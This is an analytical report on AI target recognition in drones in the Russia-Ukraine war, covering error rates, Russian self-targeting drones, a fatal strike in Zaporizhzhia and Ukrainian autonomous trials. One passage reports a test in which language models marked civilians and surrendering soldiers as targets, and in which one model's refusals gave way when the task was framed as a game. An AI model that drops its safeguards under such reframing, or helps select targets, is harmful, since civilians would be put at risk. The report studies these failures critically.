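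The camera can limit recognition more than the chip does. Many FPV drones still use analog video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution. Even with a digital camera, distant objects cover very few pixels. If the software processes an image 640 pixels wide and the lens has a 60-degree field of view, the image covers an area about 1,150 metres wide at a distance of 1 km, so a 7-metre truck is only about 4 pixels long. At 100 metres, the truck is almost 40 pixels long. With a 10-degree lens, the truck at 1 km is about 26 pixels long, but the image covers less than a sixth of the width, so the drone needs over six times as long to search the same ground.

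CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies are training small models on small datasets. These models fit on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly when conditions change. The Defense Ministry's Avengers team, which builds software to analyze drone video, found that several specialized models were much more accurate than one general model.

The team had learned early that a model can depend narrowly on its training images. In 2022 it trained models on roadside camera footage to follow Russian columns. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, that footage became less useful, and the team had to work with drone video, which showed the same vehicles at different angles, sizes and resolutions. This meant labeling a new set of images, with help from volunteers and private companies.

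Even a dataset that sounds large may be modest. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises training on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make a film of just over nine hours at 24 images a second. At that rate, the 1,700 images in the Shuvo collection would last 71 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair, because carefully chosen photographs vary far more than consecutive frames of film, but it is a good reason to ask what the images show before judging a dataset by its size.

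The hardware falls into two broad price ranges. The Fourth Law's guidance module, with a camera and a small computer, costs $50 to $100. An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a more powerful computer for robots and other civilian machines, costs hundreds of dollars. According to the Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, cheap boards are enough for image-matching navigation and target lock, while modules like the Orin can detect and classify possible targets. The division is not strict. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its object recognition ran efficiently on very cheap hardware, although it was still testing automatic targeting based on it.

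### How the search area changes the errors

One hypothetical program recognizes 95 percent of military trucks and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian vehicles. A weaker one recognizes 70 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent. The table shows how each would perform in a wide area with 1,000 civilian vehicles and in a narrow one with 10. Each area has 10 military trucks.

| Software and area | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
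|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, wide area | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| Good software, narrow area | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Weak software, wide area | 7 | 50 | 88% |
| Weak software, narrow area | 7 | 0.5 | 7% |

In the wide area, the good software flags slightly more civilian vehicles than military ones. If ten one-way drones each attacked a different flagged vehicle chosen at random, about five would hit civilian vehicles. Even the weak software is much safer in the narrow area than the good software is in the wide one.

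A narrow search area therefore makes up for weak recognition. To get the same result in the wide area, engineers would have to cut the good software's false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. A crew can achieve it by choosing a smaller search area, provided that area contains few civilian vehicles.

Even in the narrow area, an average of 0.1 wrong flags per mission means about one wrong flag in every ten missions. Repeated passes can add to that. If a drone swept the same square six times, as in the earlier example, and the 1 percent risk applied independently on each pass, a civilian vehicle would have nearly a 6 percent chance of being flagged at least once. The real figure would probably be lower, because software that correctly ignores a van on the first pass will tend to ignore it on the next.

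### What tests have measured

No public error rate exists for target recognition on drones in combat. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of related software. The researchers, from European research institutes and defense companies, tried eight families of publicly available networks on footage of people, tanks and other vehicles recorded in France and Norway. The footage was new and private, so nobody could have used it to train the networks.

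The best network scored 29.3 percent for average precision. This measure reaches 100 percent only if the software finds every object, raises no false alarms and places the boxes accurately enough, so it isn't the share of objects found. On a stricter version of the measure, no network scored above 10 percent for small objects seen from the air (those covering less than about 32 by 32 pixels). Every network in its original form scored at least 58 percent for people who appeared large in the picture.

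The test probably underestimates what purpose-built military software can do. The networks were trained on civilian images, and they lost points when the box they drew around a tank left out its gun barrel, an error that would hardly matter to someone looking for the tank. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised one network's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 percent but lowered its score on ground-level images from 26.9 to 18.9 percent.

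Larger networks did better than smaller ones in this test. This is compatible with the Avengers team's preference for small models, because the Ukrainian models learn from the kind of footage they will have to analyze. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. They also merged civilian and military vehicles into one class, so the test couldn't measure how often software mistakes a bus for an army truck. They note that a person would have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat.

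Shuvo and colleagues did train their network on military images. Depending on the type of image, 25 to 38 percent of its detections were wrong, and it missed a third to almost half of the objects. The images came from a single dataset, so the software may do worse on an unfamiliar battlefield. The share of wrong detections would also rise if the camera flew over many more civilian vehicles than the dataset contains, for the reason the table shows.

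Results from military users are less detailed. Ukraine's Defense Ministry said in 2025 that Avengers could identify about 70 percent of enemy equipment in video and detect an object in 2.2 seconds, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*. Avengers is a video analysis platform rather than a module on a drone, and the 70 percent figure doesn't include false alarms. Older Bloomberg figures, cited by Kyiv Independent, show that the American Project Maven identified tanks close to 60 percent of the time, while soldiers did so 84 percent of the time. These percentages can't be compared across systems because they measure different things on different images, and they don't show that software reliably recognizes whatever its camera sees.

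### Decoys, snow and surrender

Bad weather can make recognition much worse. Maven's success rate fell to 30 percent in snow. Fog, rain and darkness also weaken ordinary and infrared cameras. CSIS adds that dense urban areas often confuse even sophisticated software and well-trained operators. Simulated conditions are a poor substitute for real ones. Shuvo and colleagues imitated night vision by brightening ordinary images and tinting them green. Their network scored higher on these than on plain grayscale versions, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in the dark.

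Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery positions. CSIS says in one place that recognition software can expose decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, and in another that these confuse algorithms as well as people. Both claims can be true at different times, because a network may learn to recognize last month's decoys, but the enemy then builds different ones. CSIS reports that engineers frequently retrain their models for this reason, and the Avengers team's test images include tanks hidden in bushes or under nets. Other sensors can also help, such as the thermal camera on the American Skydio X10D, which lets an operator see whether a vehicle has been running recently.

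These mistakes usually mean that the attacker loses a drone or a real target escapes. Mistakes about people can be far more serious. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, but none of the seven classes in the Shuvo collection would distinguish a soldier with his hands up from one who is fighting. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who said he saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A soldier in that position may have only a drone's camera to surrender to. If a pilot is watching, the pilot can recognize the gesture and hold back.

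Much larger models have made mistakes of this kind. The American company Vals AI gave 14 general-purpose models nearly 200 views of a computer-generated battlefield in eastern Ukraine and asked them to mark military targets. Some models marked civilians, medics, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses. GPT-6 Astra did so in 6 percent, but in 92 percent when the researchers presented the task as a computer game.

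Those percentages include correctly marked tanks, so they are not error rates. The researchers were testing whether safeguards would stop the models from helping with autonomous weapons, and Astra's low figure may show only that it usually refused. The models are far too large to run on a cheap drone, and their developers didn't build them for target recognition. Still, the test suggests that more computing power alone won't solve the problem of recognizing surrender.

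Accusations from the enemy add little evidence about what a drone can recognize. In April 2026 TASS's *Kiev’s AI-powered drones are half-baked, cannot distinguish targets* quoted a Russian military expert, Vitaly Kiselev, as saying that Ukraine's AI drones can't tell civilian vehicles from military ones. He offered no evidence and praised Russia's own software in the same interview. Both armies' drones do have difficulty making this distinction.

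### Do the limits act as a brake?

Some of these limits restrict what drones can do. A drone whose network has only a few classes can look for only a few kinds of object by itself. Short endurance also keeps the search area small. If the camera in the earlier example needs a narrower view to recognize trucks, reducing the strip from 500 to 175 metres, the drone can search less than 9 square km instead of 25. Because the software needs frequent retraining, an army can't buy it once and rely on it for years.

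Unreliable recognition also gives commanders a reason to keep missions short. One expert told UNN that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area and then let it search for the target alone. He warned that if the drone had to fly 200 km by itself, an error on the way could make it a danger to civilians or its own side.

Hardware is becoming less of a limit on what small onboard computers can recognize. According to Molfar, the image-matching unit on Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg and works with a processor running at around 25 MHz. A credit-card-sized board with a processor at least 60 times as fast by clock speed can now do the same job. Even a computer costing several hundred dollars may be worth buying if it prevents enough failed attacks, though the savings CSIS reports come from automatic guidance in the final approach, not from recognition.

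The shortage of training data is also easing. Ukraine's unmanned systems produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, and in 2026 the Defense Ministry opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure service where companies can train models on realistic battlefield data. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. Much of that footage may show empty fields, and people or other software will still have to label the useful parts.

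The list of classes a network can recognize is becoming easier to change. YOLO-World, one of the networks Liezenga and colleagues tested, can look for objects that a user names in words, without new training for each one. It scored 27.1 percent, close to the best result. A crew could in principle type a different list before each flight, though a person would still choose what is on it.

More fundamentally, recognizing only a few classes of target doesn't limit the area a weapon can search. Israel's Harpy recognizes only radars but can search for them for hours. Similarly, an army can put a program that recognizes only trucks on a long-range drone and release it over a whole district. The drone would make many more errors there than over a single field, but it would still fly and attack without better software.

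Whether errors hold an army back depends on how willing it is to tolerate them. Molfar argues that even with an error rate of 25 percent, the number of cheap weapons would cancel out the disadvantage. This makes sense if a quarter of the drones find nothing, since launching a third more would make up for the loss. It makes no sense for the people on the ground if a quarter of the drones attack the wrong object, because 1,000 drones would then make 250 such attacks and launching more would add to them.

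Russian attack drones have carried the more capable computers despite their price. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin module with readable object-recognition software in the wreckage after a strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

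## Russian drones that pick their own target

More than a year before the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin computer in the V2U, a small fixed-wing Russian loitering munition. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, said in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. If so, Russia had already gone beyond target lock, which needs a pilot to mark the target. Several other Russian weapons carry the same computer, but its ability to recognize targets doesn't prove that those weapons have been allowed to select them.

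### Inside the V2U

HUR first spotted the V2U at a public event in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. The electric version carries a warhead of about 3 kg, and estimates of its range run from 40 to 80 km. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day. That would be at most about 1,500 a month, in a year when Ukraine was using more than 200,000 FPV drones a month.

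HUR thinks the drone navigates by image matching. A downward-facing laser sensor may also measure the shape of the terrain, much as the Tomahawk's radar altimeter did. The agency said the drone's single GPS module "probably indicates" that Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, a Ukrainian news report.

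HUR was firmer about targets, listing autonomous target search and selection as a feature of the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds that the drone reportedly runs a neural network that can spot vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, which would be a very wide range of targets. The trade publication Calibre Defence wrote that the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces if its software was trained well enough, but that there was "likely a lot of nuance" in that assessment.

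The Institute for the Study of War was more sceptical in June 2025. It judged that such drones still needed an operator, for example to identify a target, and generally needed some communication with that operator. HUR found a mobile network modem in the V2U of that time, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, and a pilot could use this link to fly the drone by video. So the V2U may have been able to pick its own target in mid-2025, but a person could also have picked it.

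### Taking out the modem

The V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems, but CSIS reports that those recovered in October and November had no modem or other equipment for outside communication. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, whereas its earlier study of Ukraine found that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. However, CSIS still describes the Russian result as independence in narrow functions.

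A drone without a radio has no radio link to jam and emits no radio signal to detect. Its crew also cannot steer it, see through its camera or call it back. The missing modem is strong evidence on each of these points.

The lack of a modem is much weaker evidence about who selects the target. A drone that flies to a stored position and explodes there doesn't need a modem either. CSIS also describes a reconnaissance version of the V2U with extra batteries in place of the warhead and a parachute for landing. It could photograph an area and return without using a radio link or selecting a target. The case that the V2U selects its own targets therefore depends on the combination of no link, a computer able to run recognition software, and accounts of how the drones behaved at the front.

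The V2U's missing modem counts against the idea that autonomy is only a fallback. Target-lock software finishes an attack if the link fails, but the V2U launches without a link and flies alone even when nobody is jamming. Jamming still explains the design, since removing the link is the surest way to defeat it, apart from using a cable. Fiber-optic drones keep the pilot by using a cable, which reduces their range and payload, while the V2U's Russian designers gave up the pilot.

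### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

The best-known account of V2U drones choosing their own targets describes an attack in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region. Long War Journal relays Beskrestnov's description of seven drones that apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. The drones formed a circle and then dived. CSIS describes what seems to be the same attack and says the drones deviated from a planned mission to carry it out.

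If that is accurate, the drones' behavior would be close to open-ended pursuit, because they would have left the place their crew had set. But people on the ground can't see a flight plan, and neither account explains how anyone determined the original mission.

The date of the Velykyi Burluk attack also makes it less likely that the drones picked their own targets. In May 2025 the V2U still had its modem, so an operator could have seen the vehicles and sent the drones in. Ukrainian air defense experts later told The New York Times that Russia began testing self-targeting on the V2U a few months before May 2026, and that some of those tests covered only the final approach. The Romanian outlet Antena 3 includes both details in its long account of the Times report. That timing fits the drones without modems much better than it fits the Velykyi Burluk attack.

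John Hardie, the Long War Journal analyst, raises two further possibilities if the software did find the targets and they were civilian. The software may not have been able to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because Ukrainian troops often drive them.

The drones may also have coordinated with each other. They had different colors painted on their wings, perhaps so that each could recognize its neighbors by camera. Beskrestnov told Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, that V2Us fly in groups of seven or eight and begin evasive maneuvers if one disappears. CSIS finds this plausible but says it can't confirm its inference about the markings. Such maneuvers wouldn't show that the drones choose their own targets, because drones could also perform them on the way to a target that a person had chosen.

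### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia builds in large numbers. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. The ordinary models have a simple target lock, which follows an object without identifying it.

A different kind of Molniya appeared in 2026. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, described one that had hit a Ukrainian installation. It carried only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna. He had previously seen this setup only on the V2U, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. On July 3, the Ukrainian news site DSnews reported his warning that Russia had begun using the autonomous version in large numbers at Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 km from the front.

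Three days later, about six of these drones flew toward the city. None of them transmitted radio signals, according to the region's military governor, the commander of the city's air defenses and a crew on duty that day. Their operators had programmed them to fly to a particular gas station. Stored pictures of the terrain would have kept them on course. Ukrainian officials and experts believe that near the station, the software on one drone searched for an object it had been trained to recognize, most likely propane tanks, and turned the drone to attack it.

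Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* recounts that the drone hit the wall of an apartment building short of its destination and exploded near people who were sheltering. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, also died of their injuries. The New York Times published its investigation of the strike on August 24, 2026.

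Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her claim does not cover soldiers, Ukrainian weapons or attacks that nobody investigated. It is also slightly at odds with the CSIS study, which says Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties, though "casualties" can include injuries as well as deaths.

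The software does not appear to have selected the three people who died. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall, so the deaths may have had more to do with poor flying than with target selection. But if the drone changed course toward the tanks it had just recognized, its target selection may have put the building in its path. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall in time.

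### How good the evidence is

The Times relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Four kinds of evidence bear on the strike, and they establish different things.

The missing antennas indicate that nobody was flying the drones. The officials who examined the wreckage also concluded that software was choosing the targets, but Antena 3 acknowledges that a missing antenna alone wouldn't prove this, since the drone could have been following a preset route.

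The Jetson Orin adds to the evidence for autonomous targeting because a drone on a preset route wouldn't need such a capable computer. Nvidia identified the module from the reporters' photographs but could not confirm what it had been used for. It might have been used to navigate by image matching, although much cheaper boards can do that.

The stored terrain images suggest a navigation system but are not direct evidence about target selection. Any drone that flies without satellite navigation or a pilot needs something similar, even if it is aimed at a fixed point.

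The code is by far the most important evidence. Ukrainian officials say the module was not encrypted, so they could read which kinds of objects the drone was trained to recognize and attack, including propane tanks. The drone also had no antennas, so nobody could have marked a tank for it during the flight. Together, these findings leave little doubt that the drone picked its own target. The main alternative is that the recognition software was switched off or still being tested while the drone flew to a fixed position.

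Outsiders have had to rely on the officials' account of the code. The officials showed the Times reporters the remains of two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the modules inside. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Retellings differ on which drones' software the investigators read. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to modules from this attack as well as from intact test drones, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions modules from other drones.

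Ukraine has an interest in the story because it wants tighter controls on Western electronics and more help with air defense. But two facts suggest the officials believe what they say. Beskrestnov gave his warning before the strike, so he did not invent the autonomous Molniya to explain these deaths. Zaporizhzhia has since taken steps to make propane tanks harder for software to recognize, according to Tom's Hardware. Those steps would not help against drones flying to fixed coordinates.

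Russia has therefore probably sent Molniya drones to Zaporizhzhia that pick their own targets, though it is somewhat less certain that the fatal drone did so. The officials' best guess is that it was heading for propane tanks. An outside laboratory could raise confidence in these conclusions by examining the fatal drone's module (if it survived), its mission settings, and any record of its last seconds of flight.

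People who accept the finding still describe the drone very differently. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defenses, compared what is coming to the film *Terminator*. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to pursue certain objects. Kushnikov's description fits the evidence better, because software that looks for a tank near a place somebody has chosen doesn't have to understand or plan anything.

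### Russian silence and outside analysis

Russia does not appear to have responded officially to the findings, though the lack of a denial doesn't mean much, since armies seldom discuss experimental weapons. On September 4 the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported that Molniyas were using AI to find and hit targets by themselves. This doesn't confirm the Ukrainian claim, because Lenta.ru was repeating Beskrestnov's words from a Telegram channel.

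Russian industry is more open about target recognition. In November 2025 the state corporation Rostec announced that it was mass-producing camera systems that use a neural network to detect targets for attack drones, according to the Russian magazine Expert. The magazine distinguishes sharply between software that guides a drone to an object and software that decides what to attack. Rostec's announcement concerns detection, which a system can do while leaving that decision to an operator.

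Rob Lee of the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute has given the most specific account of any outside analyst. He said in December 2026 that Russia's 50th unmanned systems brigade was attacking Zaporizhzhia with AI-equipped Molniyas and Kyiv with Gerans, the Russian version of the Shahed. According to OBOZ.UA's summary of his comments, some of these drones act entirely on their own and others combine software with remote control. Lee also said that the recognition software produces many false positives and that nobody should use it without a human.

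His view supports the Ukrainian account, but the summaries don't give his basis for telling the two kinds of drone apart. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". The removal of the V2U's modem is a good example, because Ukraine could jam the modem, which connected the drone to a human.

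### Gerans, the MS001 and the S-71M

The same software could do more damage on larger, longer-range weapons. For most of these, the evidence that they choose their own targets is either the parts found in them or a Ukrainian official's statement.

The MS001 is a modified Shahed that Ukraine shot down in June 2025. TechSpot reported that a Ukrainian general, Klochkov, called it a "digital predator" that identifies targets and selects the most important ones without coordinates. The wreckage contained a Jetson Orin and a thermal camera, but also a radio modem that could send data back or link the drone to others. The modem may have let an operator see what the drone saw and influence the attack. Shostal's *Self-choosing Targets* relays much the same description from a Ukrainian businessman's Facebook post, which adds no independent evidence.

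Beskrestnov has also reported a "Geran Seeker" with automatic target recognition and guidance. It could be a drone that searches for a target on its own, or one that corrects its final approach to a building planners have already selected.

More is known about the faster, jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5. In a November 2026 study, the Molfar Intelligence Institute traces their navigation to a small image-matching module called Susanin, which is also on the Molniya. Molfar treats navigation without satellites and target lock as established Russian capabilities. It attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the stronger claim that some drones and cruise missiles can search for and choose targets.

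Molfar also documents several years of Russian interest. In 2023 a founder of the drone maker Albatross told the defense ministry about talks on a guidance system for FPV drones. A researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology later appeared on patents for recognizing military equipment. These patents and letters are evidence of intent, but Molfar believes that hardware and software are no longer obstacles and that an army can stop requiring an operator to confirm targets.

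In 24 Канал's *Ориентируются без GPS и атакуют гражданские объекты*, the military analyst Oleh Katkov says the Geran-5 flies to a set area, looks for objects from a stored list in order of priority and attacks them without an operator. He also says Russia is training the software to attack buses and cars, and that this explains hits near Kyiv's opera house and a shopping center. He bases this on "available information" that he doesn't identify. The module he describes is the cheap kind that Molfar associates with navigation and target lock, so its presence isn't enough to support his claim.

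The hits in Kyiv have other possible explanations. Beskrestnov said in December that Russia was attacking the city more or less blindly with autonomous guidance, which could mean the drones recognized targets poorly or made navigation errors. Lee reports that Gerans have become more dangerous to moving objects such as trains, but he links this to better ways of controlling the drones. A train can move after a drone is launched, so the drone must either recognize it or have a person watching through a link. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports the expert's forecast that Russia will build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and wants to put AI in them.

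There is even less evidence about the S-71M Monokhrom, a new cruise missile. On August 12, 2026, HUR reported a Jetson Orin in one, made in March 2025, but claimed in its headline only that this may indicate the use of AI, judging by the page that The Insider links to. HUR's breakdown of a similarly named missile, the S-71K, lists only a basic flight control system and inertial navigation, according to Kyiv Post. Image matching alone could explain why the S-71M's designers added the computer.

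| Weapon | Evidence | Does it select targets? |
|---|---|---|
| V2U, late 2025 | Capable computer, camera, no modem | Likely, but inferred from parts and reported behavior |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia | Similar drones seen by reporters; officials describe a list of target classes | Best supported, though not shown for the fatal drone |
| MS001 | Capable computer, thermal camera, radio modem | Inferred from parts and a general's statement |
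| Geran-4 and Geran-5 | Navigation by camera | Claimed by analysts, with no public proof |
| S-71M | Capable computer | Inferred from a single part |

### Was the mission bounded?

Only the Zaporizhzhia strike has been reported in enough detail to judge it on most of the seven dimensions. The V2U without a modem is a useful comparison, though much of its column depends on whether HUR and CSIS are right about the software.

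| Dimension | Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | V2U without a modem |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | One gas station and its surroundings, by most accounts | Unknown, but at most about 40 square km for the electric version |
| Time allowed | Unknown, with battery life as the outer limit | Unknown, with battery life as the outer limit |
| Target class | Probably propane tanks; officials have not released the full list | Reportedly vehicles, infrastructure and people |
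| Who picks the object and the aim point | A person picked the station, and the software picked the object | The software, if HUR is right |
| Switching targets | Unknown | Unknown |
| Number of attacks | One per drone, with about six drones | One per drone, in groups of up to eight |
| Recall | None | None |

A gas station and its surroundings might cover a square 100 metres on each side, or 0.01 square km, which is 1/2,500 of the 25 square km a drone could search in the half-hour example. The mission looks bounded in place and kind of target, but nobody could stop it. At 100 km/h, a drone needs more than eight minutes to cover the 14 km from the front, about seven times as long as an FPV drone flies after locking on from 2 km. Anyone could have pulled in for fuel during those eight minutes.

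Whether the Molniya counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what its target was. If the target was the gas station, a person selected it and the software only chose the aim point, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US directive. If the target was a particular tank, the software selected it. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks whether the user knows the specific target and the precise time and place of the strike. The operators at Zaporizhzhia knew the place fairly well but not the tank or the moment, so the software's role was real but small.

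These limits did not protect the people at the station, because the person who set them had aimed the drone at a civilian site. Russia's tests in the city have also targeted military recruitment centers, according to the officials, and it is unclear why gas stations were targeted. A narrow search area lowers the risk of hitting the wrong object only if the area is lawful to attack.

Some experts argue that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons, because shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they are about to hit. The Molniya had a camera, but training a system to recognize propane tanks does not enable it to spare people. For that, its developers must also train it to recognize people and break off the attack, and the officials' account of the code does not mention such a step.

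The same drone could fly a much wider mission without new recognition software. A Molniya-2 has a range of up to 80 km. After the flight from the front, it would have at most 66 km left, enough to search 33 square km with a camera that covers a 500-metre strip. An outside observer could not tell the two missions apart. Hindustan Times notes that a drone that needs a pilot to mark the target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that doesn't. A treaty that allowed one and banned the other would therefore depend on software that investigators can usually recover only from wreckage.

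The officials who read the Molniya's code have not published what the drone was to do if it found no tanks at the gas station. That information would show whether the mission was as narrow as it looks, with orders to crash or dive at a fixed spot, or whether the drone was free to fly on and search the next street.

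## Ukrainian trials of drones without an operator

Ukraine has also launched drones that picked their own targets, according to a Ukrainian manufacturer and a former defense minister. The manufacturer described a single trial near the front in about 2024, and the minister described a series of tests in Crimea. Nobody has published wreckage, code or video from these trials, so the public evidence is weaker than for the Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia, where reporters at least saw and photographed the computers from similar drones.

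### Ten quadcopters in "Terminator" mode

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, spoke about the trial at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. He said it took place about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. New Scientist published his account on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), and Ars Technica also covered it.

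24 Канал, which draws on both articles, gives this sequence:

1. A crew launched ten quadcopters toward an area that people had chosen.
2. The drones flew there by themselves.
3. In "Terminator" mode, they used AI to search the area and attack what they found.
4. Afterwards, pilots flew ordinary drones over the area to check the results.

The crew had no control link or video after launch. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The piloted drones found "a couple of soldiers, and one truck".

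Recognition software marks only the classes of object it was trained on, so "everything" can't be literally true. The reported results suggest that those classes included people and vehicles, but nobody has published the list.

### How much the evidence supports

Kokhanovskyy is the only public source for the trial. UNITED24 Media wrote in August 2026 that his statements were still the only evidence that such a weapon had killed soldiers. Ukraine's government had not confirmed the trial, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

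The date of the trial is also imprecise. 24 Канал places it during one of Ukraine's counteroffensives, while Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* refers to "the" counteroffensive. Ukraine's large counteroffensive was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking at Chasiv Yar. The trial could have taken place during a local Ukrainian counterattack in 2024, or during the 2023 counteroffensive, three years before the interview instead of two.

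The cause of the deaths is inferred from what the piloted drones' cameras showed later. Artillery, mines and piloted drones were killing people every day on that part of the front, so bodies and a wrecked truck were common sights. Pictures of the same ground just before the launch, or quadcopter wreckage beside the truck, would make the inference much stronger, but Kokhanovskyy didn't mention either.

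He also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on human approval. A story about drones that work without people helps him with both. But if he had invented the success, he would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck, and the ZIR kit that CSIS examined suggests that the technology was feasible.

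The trial therefore probably took place in some form, but the claim that the drones killed the soldiers is weaker. Many retellings don't separate the two claims. Tom's Hardware presented the deaths as fact in its headline, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a "swarm" killed "at least two combatants", and that these were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The Libyan claim is no better supported, so neither case can safely be counted as the first such killing.

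### Did the drones do better than pilots?

Even if the drones did all the damage, the result was modest. Three of the ten drones succeeded if it took a separate one to hit each soldier and the truck, but if the soldiers were in or beside the truck, just one drone may have done all the damage.

CSIS collected estimates that ten ordinary FPV drones would hit one or two targets, while ten with target lock would hit seven or eight.

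The comparison with piloted drones is rough, because a pilot usually launches after someone has spotted a target, and the trial area may have held very few targets. The ten drones may also have wasted attacks by diving at the same target, since none of the accounts describes them coordinating. Still, one trial with one to three hits gives an army little reason to stop using pilots.

### Why it reportedly happened only once

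24 Канал attributes the lack of a second trial to rules that in effect forbid AI from making the final decision to strike. UNIAN, summarizing Ars Technica, adds practical reasons: such an attack needs careful planning, it could hit friendly troops or civilians, and it is unclear how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with pilots. These practical reasons are the journalists' own, and no officer has publicly said that they ended the experiment.

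Friendly troops would be at risk on a front like the one at Chasiv Yar. Suppose the nearest Ukrainian trench is 1 km from the edge of the area. A quadcopter flying at 60 km/h covers that distance in one minute, so a brief navigation error could put it over Ukrainian troops. Software that recognizes people doesn't distinguish between the two armies. Commanders would have to keep every patrol and evacuation team out of the area, and away from its edges, until the last drone's battery was empty. A pilot who sees a friendly soldier can turn away, which makes most of this planning unnecessary.

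The explanation based on rules is incomplete. If the rule existed at the time of the trial, someone either broke it or granted an exception. If it came later, it explains why nobody has openly repeated the trial, but not how the army came to approve the first one.

### What the rule on human approval is

UNITED24 Media says the Defense Ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Neither UNITED24 Media nor 24 Канал names an order, gives its date or quotes its text.

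Both of UNITED24 Media's statements could be true if the ministry sets conditions for particular weapons but has no general policy. The most specific accounts concern interceptors. 24 Канал reports that a person must still confirm the attack when Kokhanovskyy's system is used to shoot down Shahed-type drones. That requirement applies to one kind of product, and it is unclear whether a written rule extends it to drones that attack people on the ground.

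Officers' accounts match the rule. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment told reporters that his unit's drones can lock on to targets, track them and steer themselves over the last few metres. He said the unit does not use drones that select and strike targets without an operator, according to a longer version of the 24 Канал article. His statement is direct evidence about his own regiment, but not about what a special unit might have tried elsewhere.

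Officials have also been preparing for more automation. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, deputy defense minister Yuriy Myronenko says a highly automated interceptor does not exist yet, but "we have partly implemented it in some devices". The BBC also found Ukrainian developers cautious about defenses that depend entirely on AI.

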